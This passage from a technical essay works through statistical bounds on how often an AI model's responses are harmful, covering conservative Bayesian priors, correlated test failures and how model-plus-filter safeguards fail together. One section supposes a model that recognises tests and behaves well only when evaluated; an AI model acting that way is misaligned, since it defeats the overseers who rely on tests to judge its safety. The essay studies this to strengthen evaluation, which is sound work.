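where $E$ is the average over the prior. Someone who is certain that the rate is 1% will get 1% from this formula, however many clean trials they see. Someone who is certain that it is 99% will get 99%, even after 520 clean trials that they would have thought practically impossible. Both people are coherent, and both treat the trials as exchangeable. The coherent bounds on the next trial are therefore 0 and 1, and more clean tests don't narrow them.

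Exchangeability does limit the chance, judged before any testing, that $n$ clean trials will come first and a harmful one right after them. That chance is the numerator above. For a single rate, $p(1-p)^n$ is largest when $p=1/(n+1)$, and an average over rates can't exceed the largest value, so

$$P(n\text{ clean, then harm})\;\le\;\frac{n^n}{(n+1)^{n+1}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{e\,(n+1)}$$

For 520 trials, the limit is about 0.07%, assuming the series could be extended indefinitely and remain exchangeable. If the evaluator judges only the 520 trials and the next one exchangeable, the limit is $1/521$, or 0.19%. Drawing every slip from a bag of 521, with just one marked "harmful", reaches this limit because the marked slip is equally likely to come out at any point, including last.

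Suppose a regulator approves every model that passes 520 tests. Whatever mix of models developers submit, the chance that a submitted model passes and then gives a harmful response to the next prompt is at most 0.07%. But the harm rate among the models that pass can be much higher. If every submitted model had a harm rate of 1%, only about 0.5% of them would pass, and each of those would still have a 1% chance of harm on its next response.

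### A chance that the system never fails

The bound on the next trial is useless because the prior might make a clean run almost impossible. One further judgment can exclude that. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of $\alpha$ to the claim that the system never fails. If the rest of the prior sits at a single rate $q$, the chance of harm after a clean run is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-q)^n}$$

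If no single rate pushes this fraction above some value, no mixture of rates can either, so the evaluator only has to find the $q$ that makes the fraction largest. The fraction is small when $q is very high, because the clean run almost rules out such a rate, and when $q$ is very low, because the system would hardly ever fail. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 520 clean trials, the worst rate is about 1 in 400, and the chance of harm on the next trial is at most about 0.054%. With the same $\alpha$, the limit after any long run of $n$ clean trials is about $0.28/n$.

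The limit depends on $\alpha$, the probability the evaluator gives to "never fails", but less than one might expect. It rises to about 0.21% if $\alpha$ is 10% and falls to about 0.008% if $\alpha$ is 90%.

This method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, developed for assessing safety-critical software. The assessor states a few constraints on the prior and then takes the worst result among all priors that satisfy them. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies the method to software that might have no dangerous faults. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% probability that the software has none, and a fleet of cars then runs it for a year without a failure. The chance of another year without a failure is above 80% under every allowed prior. If the initial probability is 90%, that chance is above 95%.

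The guarantee weakens as the forecast covers more responses. After 520 clean tests, the worst-case chance that a chatbot gives a million harmless responses in a row is about 50.1%, barely more than the 50% that the evaluator assumed at the start. The tests can't rule out a harm rate of, say, 1 in 100,000, at which a million responses would almost certainly include a harmful one.

### Why a gloomy prior can be optimistic

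Assuming that every failure rate is equally likely if the system can fail at all can make the estimated chance of harm too low. This uniform prior looks very pessimistic because its average failure rate is 50%, but Strigini and Povyakalo call its conservatism "deceptive". It puts only 1% of its weight on rates below 1%, which a clean run of 520 tests could easily miss. Combined with a 50% chance that the system never fails, it gives a chance of harm on the next trial after that run of about 0.0004%, roughly 146 times lower than the worst case.

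The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. The rate that most worsens a forecast for one response differs from the rate that most worsens a forecast for a million. An assessor must therefore search for the worst prior again for each claim and can't reuse one that was conservative for another.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of ranges of the failure rate, each with a stated prior probability. The worst prior always puts all of a range's probability at a single point. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 tasks. With a full uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean tests. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the rate is below 1 in a million, above 1 in 10,000, or in between, the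 requirement rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the prior's shape inside the three ranges, which the assessor may never have considered.

Failures are much harder to accommodate, because a single one proves that the system can fail and reduces the probability of "never fails" to zero. If that probability was the prior's only constraint, the worst-case probability of failure on the next trial returns to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo accept this, since engineers who see a supposedly flawless product fail would withdraw it and investigate anyway. A prior with three ranges can still support the claim after a failure. In Salako and Muhammad's example, one failure raises the total number of tests needed to 52,320. But if the middle range had extended above about 1 in 4,600, no number of later successes could have restored the claim.

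### Driverless cars and the price of prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference can also bound the failure rate itself. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019) asked how many miles without a death would show that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The car's developers aim for a hundredth of that rate, and before road testing begins, the assessor assigns a probability of $\alpha$ to their having achieved it.

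Let $\varepsilon$ be the developers' goal and $b$ the limit that the assessor wants to establish. The worst prior puts $\alpha$ exactly at the goal and everything else just above the limit. For 95% confidence after a clean run, the number of trials must be at least about

$$n=\frac{\ln\left[\,19\,(1-\alpha)/\alpha\,\right]}{b-\varepsilon}$$

The last column below applies the formula to a chatbot with a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000:

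| Prior probability that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Clean chatbot tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 755 |
| 50% | 273 million | 2,973 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5,191 |
| None stated (exact 95% confidence limit) | 275 million | 2,995 |

The method sometimes needs fewer tests than the standard one, because it answers a different question and uses more information. The saving in the first row comes from the prior. An assessor who started at 95% would need no tests, so the source of the 90% matters a great deal. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults, and lowering it to allow for doubts about the data. For cars, they see promise in small safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop.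 These may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods.

No amount of driving can establish a rate below the developers' goal. The assessor has said only how likely the car is to meet the goal, so under the worst prior, the car does no better than the goal.

### Walley's imprecise Beta model

Peter Walley's imprecise Beta model restricts the form of the prior instead of the probabilities of particular ranges. It includes every Beta$(st,\,s(1-t))$ prior with $t$ between 0 and 1. The number $t$ is the prior's average rate, and $s$ is the number of tests the prior is worth. After $k$ harmful results in $n$ trials, each prior gives a chance of $(k+st)/(n+s)$ for the next trial. Moving $t$ towards 0 and then towards 1 produces the bounds

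$$\frac{k}{n+s}\;\le\;P(\text{harm next})\;\le\;\frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

Before any tests, the bounds are 0% and 100%. After 520 clean tests, they are 0% and 0.19% if $s$ is 1, or 0% and 0.38% if $s$ is 2.

Walley extended the model to several categories in 1996, partly so that the answer would not depend on how the analyst divides the outcomes. With ordinary uniform priors, it does depend on this. After 520 clean tests, a uniform prior over "harmful" and "harmless" gives a 0.19% chance that the next output is harmful. If the evaluator splits harm into ten categories and puts a uniform prior on all eleven outcomes, the chance becomes 1.9%. Walley's upper bound for $s=1$ is 0.19% in both cases.

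The difficulty is choosing $s$. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley recommended a value from 1 to 2. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that $s$ is the number of observations needed to halve the distance between the bounds. With $s = 1$, the model agrees with classical one-sided limits. For 520 clean tests, its cautious 95% limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, the same as the exact method's. As $s$ grows without limit, the model includes every possible prior, so the evaluator learns nothing from the tests.

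A small $s$ can lower the upper probability too quickly when the event hasn't happened yet. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied backup components that fail together. In their data, none of 36 failure events involved three components at once. With $s=2$, their upper probability for such an event fell from 1.5% to under 0.1%, which they judged too fast. With $s=10$, it fell only to 0.33%. They recommend asking the expert how many observations without the event it would take to halve the upper probability. An evaluator who would want 100 clean tests before halving it would set $s$ to 100, which leaves an upper bound of 16% after 520 clean tests.

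Walley's upper bound has the same weakness as the uniform prior. It comes from priors whose expected failure rate is close to 100%, and a clean run lowers that expectation quickly. With $s=1$, the set of priors excludes one that puts all its probability on a 1% rate, although exchangeability allows it. For rare harms, a stated probability that the rate is below some level is easier to defend than a value of $s$, because the record of earlier models is directly relevant to that probability.

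The model can also fail when labels are imperfect. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that predictions can remain completely uninformative after any amount of data if the analyst observes the outcome only imperfectly. With perfect labels, a single clean result rules out a harm rate of 100%, but if the judge sometimes misses harm, 520 "harmless" labels are still possible at that rate, though extremely improbable. Priors with $t$ close enough to 1 then still predict harm almost every time, so the upper bound stays at 1. An evaluator can avoid this by justifying an upper limit on $t$.

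### Can a language model "never fail"?

A short program can be correct and so never fail. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives some probability to every string of tokens, including harmful ones, so its harm rate can't be exactly zero. Developers often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens, which makes some strings impossible, but the tree search described in the last section found flagged responses even with such a restriction. A simple filter outside the model, as in a two-channel system, is more likely than the model to never fail.

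Strigini and Povyakalo faced a milder version of this problem, since even a long clean record can't prove that an earlier product was flawless. They therefore propose a weaker constraint, under which the failure rate is probably very close to zero. If the evaluator gives a probability of 50% to a harm rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the limit on the next trial becomes approximately

$$\varepsilon+\frac{0.28}{n}$$

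For 520 clean tests, the weaker constraint costs very little unless $\varepsilon$ is large:

| With probability 50%, the harm rate is | Chance of harm on the next trial is at most about |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0.054% |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.054% |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 0.055% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.064% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.154% |

The approach therefore doesn't require the system to be perfect, and a developer who runs a modest number of tests has no reason to claim that it is. But more tests reduce only the second term, so the limit never falls below $\varepsilon$.

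The rates of earlier models can suggest a credible $\varepsilon$. The OpenAI rates and forecasts described earlier ranged from about 0.1 to 70 per 100,000 responses, depending on the model and the kind of harm. That record might support a 50% chance that a new model's rate for one kind of harm is below 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't support a 50% chance that the total rate is below 1 in a million. A new model may also differ from earlier ones in ways that matter, so the evaluator should lower the 50% if the model has a new architecture or a new set of tools.

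### When more clean tests reduce confidence

Everything so far assumes that a clean run of $n$ tests has probability $(1-p)^n$ when the failure rate is $p$. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this probability equals the failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is 1, every test gives the same result, so a million tests provide no more information than one.

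They then gave positive correlation a 5% probability. In the worst case, confidence in a low failure rate rose to a peak as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and has a continuous prior for the failure rate.

As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's harm rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 45% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, with independent tests in both cases. The evaluator assigns the remaining 5% to a rate of 1 in 1,000 with tests that all give the same result, perhaps because they are paraphrases of one request.

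| Clean tests | Probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

At first, the clean results are evidence against the combination of a higher failure rate and independent tests. But even a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so a million clean results are better explained by tests that can't reveal failures. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy tests and a faulty procedure for recognising failures as realistic causes. Their preliminary results suggest that the problem largely disappears if the system might never fail, because that would also explain an endless clean run.

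One harmful output can increase confidence that the rate is low. If one appeared among the 100,000 tests in the example, the results would no longer all be the same, and the probability of the lower rate would rise from 79% to over 99.9%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found cases in which a clean run gives less confidence than a run with some failures. An evaluator can get part of this benefit safely by running the same tests on a model known to fail and checking that they detect its failures.

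### Models that recognise tests

To apply a clean run to real use, the evaluator must judge the tests exchangeable with real conversations, meaning that swapping a test with a conversation leaves the probabilities unchanged. That judgment fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, because a clean test and a harmful conversation are then more probable than a harmful test and a clean conversation. This is plausible because the detector model in Williams and colleagues' study could easily tell conventional evaluations from real conversations. The result shows that there are clues a model could use, but not that a given model acts on them.

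The tests may still be exchangeable among themselves, and so may the real conversations. De Finetti's theory covers this case, known as partial exchangeability, which Fortini and Petrone also review. The evaluator then has two unknown rates of harmful output, one in tests and one in use, and a joint prior over both. Clean tests lower the expected rate in use only to the extent that the prior links the two rates. Without such a link, the bounds on the probability that the next real response is harmful are again 0 and 1.

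Even a small doubt about whether good behavior in tests carries over to real use has a large effect. Suppose the probability of "never fails" stays at 50%, but 1 percentage point of the rest of the prior moves to the possibility that the model always behaves well in tests and may do anything in use. After 520 clean tests, the worst-case chance of harm in the next real response rises from 0.054% to about 2%. More clean tests can't lower it, because a model of this kind would pass them all. If monitoring could establish that such a model would cause harm in at most 1% of real responses, the worst-case chance would fall to about 0.07%.

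The evaluator can also remove the difference between tests and use. If the developer releases the model to a limited group and reviewers then pick 520 of its responses at random, the random choice makes the reviewed and unreviewed responses exchangeable, whatever the model detected while writing them. Replaying old conversations before release approximates this, provided the model can't distinguish the replay from the original setting. Neither method covers later users or an updated model, so the evaluator has to judge again whether the new conversations are exchangeable with the sampled ones.

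## What do single rates say about many responses or several safeguards?

A harm rate applies to one response, but developers often need to know the chance that at least one of a million responses will be harmful, or that a model and its filter will both fail on the same request. Both chances depend on how often failures coincide, which the separate rates don't determine. The rates do put limits on both chances, and for these two questions the bounds from de Finetti's fundamental theorem reduce to short formulas.

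### Bounds on "at least one" and "all"

George Boole's work already implied the formulas, and Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, derived them explicitly. If $n$ events have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, then

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;P(\text{at least one})\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The lower bound holds because at least one event happens whenever the most likely one does. The upper bound holds because the number of events that happen is at least 1 whenever any of them happens, and its average is $\sum_i p_i$, so the chance of at least one can't exceed that sum.

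For all the events to happen together, the bounds are

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

The upper bound holds because the events can't all happen more often than the least likely one does. The lower bound comes from the first formula, because the chance that at least one event fails to happen is at most $\sum_i(1-p_i)$.

No tighter bounds are possible without information about how the events depend on each other. The possible outcomes can be pictured as a line of length 1, with each event as a segment whose length is its probability. If all the segments start at the same point, they overlap as much as possible and together cover only the length of the longest. If they lie end to end, they cover the sum of their lengths, or the whole line if that sum is more than 1.

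For example, suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps to complete a task, and each step has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The chance that the whole task is harmless is between 95% and 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance is 95.1%, close to the lower end.

### One in a million, a million times

If each of a million responses has a one in a million chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful responses is exactly 1. This holds under any dependence, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But the chance of at least one harmful response can be anything from one in a million to 1. The two quantities are linked by

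$$E[N]=P(N\ge 1)\times E[N\mid N\ge 1]$$

where $N$ is the number of harmful responses. With the left side fixed at 1, harm that comes in larger bursts must come less often. If the service gives a million responses a day:

| How harmful responses occur | Chance of any in a day | Average number on days with any |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one every day | 100% | 1 |
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| In bursts of 100 | 1% | 100 |
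| All million at once | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

A faulty update could cause results like those in the last two rows. Angell and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate the risk of deployment at scale. They correctly conclude that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but they also approximate the chance of at least one in a day, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, by $n\varepsilon=1$. That approximation is accurate only when $n\varepsilon$ is small, and here the full formula gives 63%.

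The first row is hard to produce in practice, because each harmful response would have to prevent others on the same day. If the responses are exchangeable and the series could continue indefinitely, they behave like independent responses with an unknown rate. Uncertainty about that rate can only lower the chance of at least one harmful response from 63%. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% chance that the rate is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of harmful responses is still 1, but the chance of at least one is only about 10%.

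Independence is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for many responses, and dropping it barely lowers the permitted rate when the tolerable risk is small. A harm rate of 1 in 100 million is enough to keep the chance of any harm in a million responses below 1%, however the responses depend on one another. Assuming independence would permit a rate only 0.5% higher. For insults or minor errors, the expected number of harmful responses is usually more useful, but if a single one could be a disaster, the chance of at least one matters more.

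### A model and its filter

For safeguards, independence is an optimistic assumption. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2% of requests, and a filter missed 5% of the harmful outputs when its makers tested it on other data. It is tempting to multiply the two and report that 0.1% of requests lead to harm that reaches the user. If $H$ is a harmful output and $M$ a miss by the filter, the correct formula is

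$$P(H\text{ and }M)=P(H)\,P(M\mid H)$$

This formula doesn't assume independence, but $P(M\mid H)$ must be the miss rate on this model's harmful outputs, and the 5% was measured on harmful outputs from another source. If nothing connects the two sets of outputs, the filter could miss anywhere from none to all of this model's harmful outputs, so the joint rate lies between 0 and 2%.

An unconditional failure rate is different, because it is a share of all the requests in question. If two safeguards fail on 2% and 5% of the same requests, the Boole-Fréchet bounds on joint failure are also 0 and 2%, against 0.1% under independence. The difference appears when the second safeguard improves:

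| What the second figure measures | Joint failure if it is 5% | Joint failure if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on harmful outputs from other data | 0 to 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Failures on the same requests | 0 to 2% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Misses on this model's harmful outputs | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Adding safeguards widens the gap between how often they would all fail together if they were independent and how often they could in the worst case. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven real techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their conclusion rests on argument,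 so it doesn't provide a correlation to use in calculations.

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests even if neither affects the other, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 10% of requests are hard, and the first safeguard fails on 20% of those and the second on 50%, independently of each other. If neither fails on easy requests, their overall failure rates are 2% and 5%, but both fail on 1% of requests, ten times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent across all requests. If the requests that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other, the two could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

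### Evidence that failures coincide

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the classic experiment, from 1984. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

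The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict. The results for individual pairs, with one program from each university, cover almost the whole range that the bounds allow:

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Observed | Largest possible |
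|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 323 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 | 71 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 1,149 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 | 260 |

Some shared faults came from similar mistakes. For instance, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programs were short and dealt with a single problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates.

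Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors.

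*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measures how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the joint rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

One comparison read models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models each made so many errors that even independent errors would often have coincided.

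Correlation matters much more when failures are rare. If two safeguards fail 2% and 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.26 between their failures gives a joint failure rate of 0.89%, about nine times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. Nobody has shown that the same correlation applies to rare safeguard failures, but even a modest-looking correlation can make the product of the individual rates far too low.

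With three or more safeguards, data on how often each pair fails together don't determine how often all of them do. Suppose each of three safeguards fails on 10% of cases and each pair fails together on 1%, as if they were independent. All three could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 1% of cases, while full independence would give 0.1%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models studied failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

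Multiple-choice tests can understate how often safeguards would fail together on open-ended output, because they give every model a chance to guess correctly. Chen tested models on 79 science questions. In multiple-choice form, the models never all failed the same question, but when they had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10.

The right bound depends on how a system combines its safeguards. If any filter can block an output, harm gets through only when every filter misses it, but a single filter can cause a false alarm, so false alarms follow the "at least one" formula. A system with two filters whose false-alarm rates are 1% and 2% would block between 2% and 3% of harmless outputs. A majority vote can reduce false alarms, but it fails whenever most of its members fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models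 answered correctly, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%. The best single model was correct on 90.5%.

### Doubt about independence

Engineers licensing a protection system with two software channels once argued that they could multiply the channels' failure rates because they had estimated each rate pessimistically. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, objected that pessimistic estimates for each channel don't necessarily offset the optimistic assumption that the channels fail independently. They proposed also asking the assessor for the probability $d$ that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would.

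Let $p_A$ be the smaller failure rate and $p_B$ the larger. If the channels are no worse than independent, they fail together at a rate of at most $p_Ap_B$. Otherwise the rate is at most $p_A$. Weighting the two cases gives

$$P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;(1-d)\,p_Ap_B+d\,p_A$$

For rates of 2% and 5%, the bound is:

| Doubt $d$ | Bound on joint failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.29% |
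| 50% | 1.05% |
| 90% | 1.81% |
| 100% | 2.00% |

The term $d\,p_A$ limits how much a second safeguard can help. If the doubt $d$ is 10%, adding one can lower the bound by at most a factor of ten, however reliable it is alone. The bound also applies only to the probability that the next request produces a harmful output. The long-run rate could still be 2% if the doubt turns out to be justified.

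Clean tests of both channels together can lower the bound. 520 such tests would reduce it from 0.29% to about 0.11% by Littlewood and Povyakalo's method. Further tests can't take it below 0.10%, because the assessor has given no reason to expect the channels to fail together less often than independent channels would. Stricter claims require much more testing. If one channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, claiming a joint rate below one in a million takes 43,667 clean tests with a doubt of 10%, but 1,055 with a doubt of 1%.

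It is hard to justify a value for $d$. Littlewood and Povyakalo cite an estimate of 14.2% from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where 23 of 162 pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. That estimate is low because 72 of the pairs included at least one program that never failed, so those pairs could not fail together. Among the other 90 pairs, the share was 26%. Even 26% may be too low for language models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, errors were positively correlated in at least 89% of the combinations of two models and a dataset. An assessor who relied on that result would set $d$ near 90% and give the second safeguard almost no credit.

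### Testing the second safeguard on the first one's failures

Testing the second safeguard on the cases that got past the first removes the need to guess how dependent the two safeguards are. For the model and its filter, this means running the filter on the model's own harmful outputs, which gives $P(M\mid H)$, the missing term in the formula.

The evaluator may already have the necessary cases. If the 2% came from 10,000 random requests, that test produced about 200 harmful outputs. If the filter misses 60 of them, its miss rate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. About 0.6% of requests would then produce a harmful output that reaches the user, six times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying 2% by 5%. If the filter instead catches all 200, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1.5%. Treating the 2% as exact, at most about 0.03% of requests would then produce a harmful output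 that reaches the user.

The 200 outputs must represent the model's harmful outputs in real use. Examples from red-teaming would again need an assumption linking them to real use. A third safeguard must be tested on the cases that got past the first two, so the sample shrinks with each layer. In the example, only 60 cases would remain for testing the third safeguard.

Evaluators should also run every safeguard on every test case, even after one has blocked it. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that a record of the whole system's successes and failures does not show whether both channels worked in a given success, only the first did, or only the second did. If many cases defeat one channel but not the other, that is evidence that their failures tend not to coincide.

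Measuring the joint failure rate becomes impractical when safeguards are extremely reliable. If two safeguards each fail on 1 in 10,000 requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1 in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than this would take about 300 million requests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

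## When are the bounds tight enough to decide?

Whether bounds are tight enough depends on the decision as well as on the evidence. A developer who would release a model at any harm rate below 1% can decide with bounds of 0.1% and 0.9%. If the limit were 0.5%, even bounds of 0.45% and 0.55% would not settle the decision, because the true rate could be on either side of the limit.

### The break-even rate

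Suppose an average response brings a benefit $b$ and a harmful one costs $c$. At a harm rate of $r$, each response has an expected net value of $b-cr$, which is zero at the break-even rate

$$r^*=\frac{b}{c}$$

If a harmful response does 100 times as much harm as an average response does good, the break-even rate $r^*$ is 1%. Let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper bounds on the harm rate. Release is worthwhile at every rate still possible if $U$ is below $r^*$, and a mistake at all of them if $L$ is above $r^*$. If $r^*$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the bounds are too wide to determine whether release is worthwhile.

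This treats harm as additive, so that twice as many harmful responses do twice the damage. It therefore doesn't suit harms where a single instance would be a disaster.

### Worst loss and worst regret

A developer with unsettled bounds still has to choose, and two cautious rules can give opposite answers.

The first rule minimises the worst-case loss. Releasing the model causes harm $cr$, which could be as much as $cU$. Withholding it forgoes the benefit $b$, which equals $cr^*$. The developer therefore releases the model only if $U<r^*$, and withholds it whenever the bounds don't settle the decision.

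The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice the developer could have made by knowing the rate. Releasing is most regrettable if the rate is $U$, and withholding is most regrettable if it is $L$:

$$\text{release: } c\,(U-r^*),\qquad \text{withhold: } c\,(r^*-L)$$

Under one rule, the developer releases if the midpoint of the bounds, $(L+U)/2$, is below the break-even rate $r^*$. Under a stricter rule, the developer releases only if the upper bound $U$ is below $r^*$. The two rules disagree when $r^*$ lies between the midpoint and $U$. With a lower bound of 0 and a break-even rate of 1%, that happens for any upper bound between 1% and 2%.

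Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours regret because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. The worst-loss rule does not account for how much good the model might do if the rate is low. But the midpoint is not an estimate of the harm rate, and using it gives equal weight to equal losses from needless refusal and harmful release. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit should raise $c$, which lowers $r^*$.

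If the developer can serve a random share of users, the worst regret falls further. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) gives the share that balances the two possible errors, which in terms of harm rates is

$$\frac{r^*-L}{U-L}$$

With bounds of 0 and 1.5% and a break-even rate of 1%, the developer would minimize its worst regret by serving two thirds of users. Per 100 requests, that regret equals a third of the harm from one harmful response, compared with half for serving everyone and the full amount for serving no one. Manski compares this approach to an investor diversifying. It suits harms that add up, but if the harm could be a disaster, serving two thirds of users may be almost as dangerous as serving everyone.

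These calculations treat the bounds as known. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the worst-loss rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data once sampling error is taken into account. Any policy that sometimes leads to release has a negative expected value if the true rate is above $r^*$, while permanent refusal never has a value below zero. A developer who applies the rule to a 95% upper limit avoids this result only by ignoring the rates above that limit.

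The regret rule does use the data, but it may not give a unique answer. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) analyzes a simple case with a normally distributed estimate. Following the midpoint is optimal if half the distance between the bounds is at most about 1.25 standard errors. Above that threshold, infinitely many policies tie for optimal, and every policy in a large class of them sometimes chooses at random. Evaluations with untested traffic are usually above the threshold. If 2% of traffic is untested, half the distance is one percentage point, while a few thousand tests for a rare harm can have a standard error of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

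Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the policy that randomises least among those that tie. In their main example, this policy can randomise only when the break-even point lies between the estimated bounds. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) adds that even then, a decision-maker can follow the estimate without randomising if the bounds extend sufficiently further on one side of that point than on the other.

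### Rules that allow several answers

Other rules only remove bad options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares two of them. An option is E-admissible if it is the best under at least one probability distribution consistent with the evidence. It is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every such distribution. The two rules agree when there are only two options, so if $r^*$ lies between the bounds, both permit either release or refusal.

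Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. In Troffaes's example, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The sure 2.35 is maximal, and the worst-loss rule also selects it. But a person who picks the second bet with a probability of 20% and the third otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. So at every probability of heads, at least one of those two bets has a higher expected payoff than the sure 2.35, which is therefore not E-admissible.

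### A worked case

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 tests drawn at random from the kinds of request that make up 98% of real use. The judge flags 3 responses, and its sensitivity is at least 80%. Nobody has tested the other 2% of traffic. The break-even rate is 1%.

The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the share flagged is 0.155%. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for missed harm gives 0.194%. Since this applies to 98% of traffic, it contributes 0.19 points to the upper bound, and the untested part contributes up to 2 points:

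| Source | Contribution to the upper bound, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flags observed | 0.06 |
| Sampling error | 0.09 |
| Harm the judge may have missed | 0.04 |
| Untested traffic | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.19 |

The lower bound is 0, because all three flags could be false alarms, so the bounds alone don't settle whether to release. The worst-loss rule leads to refusal, and so does the regret rule, since the midpoint is 1.1%. The regret rule's result is sensitive to the untested share, though. If that share were 1.8%, the midpoint would be just under 1%, and the rule would lead to release.

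The table compares what the developer could do next:

| Action | Upper bound |
|---|---|
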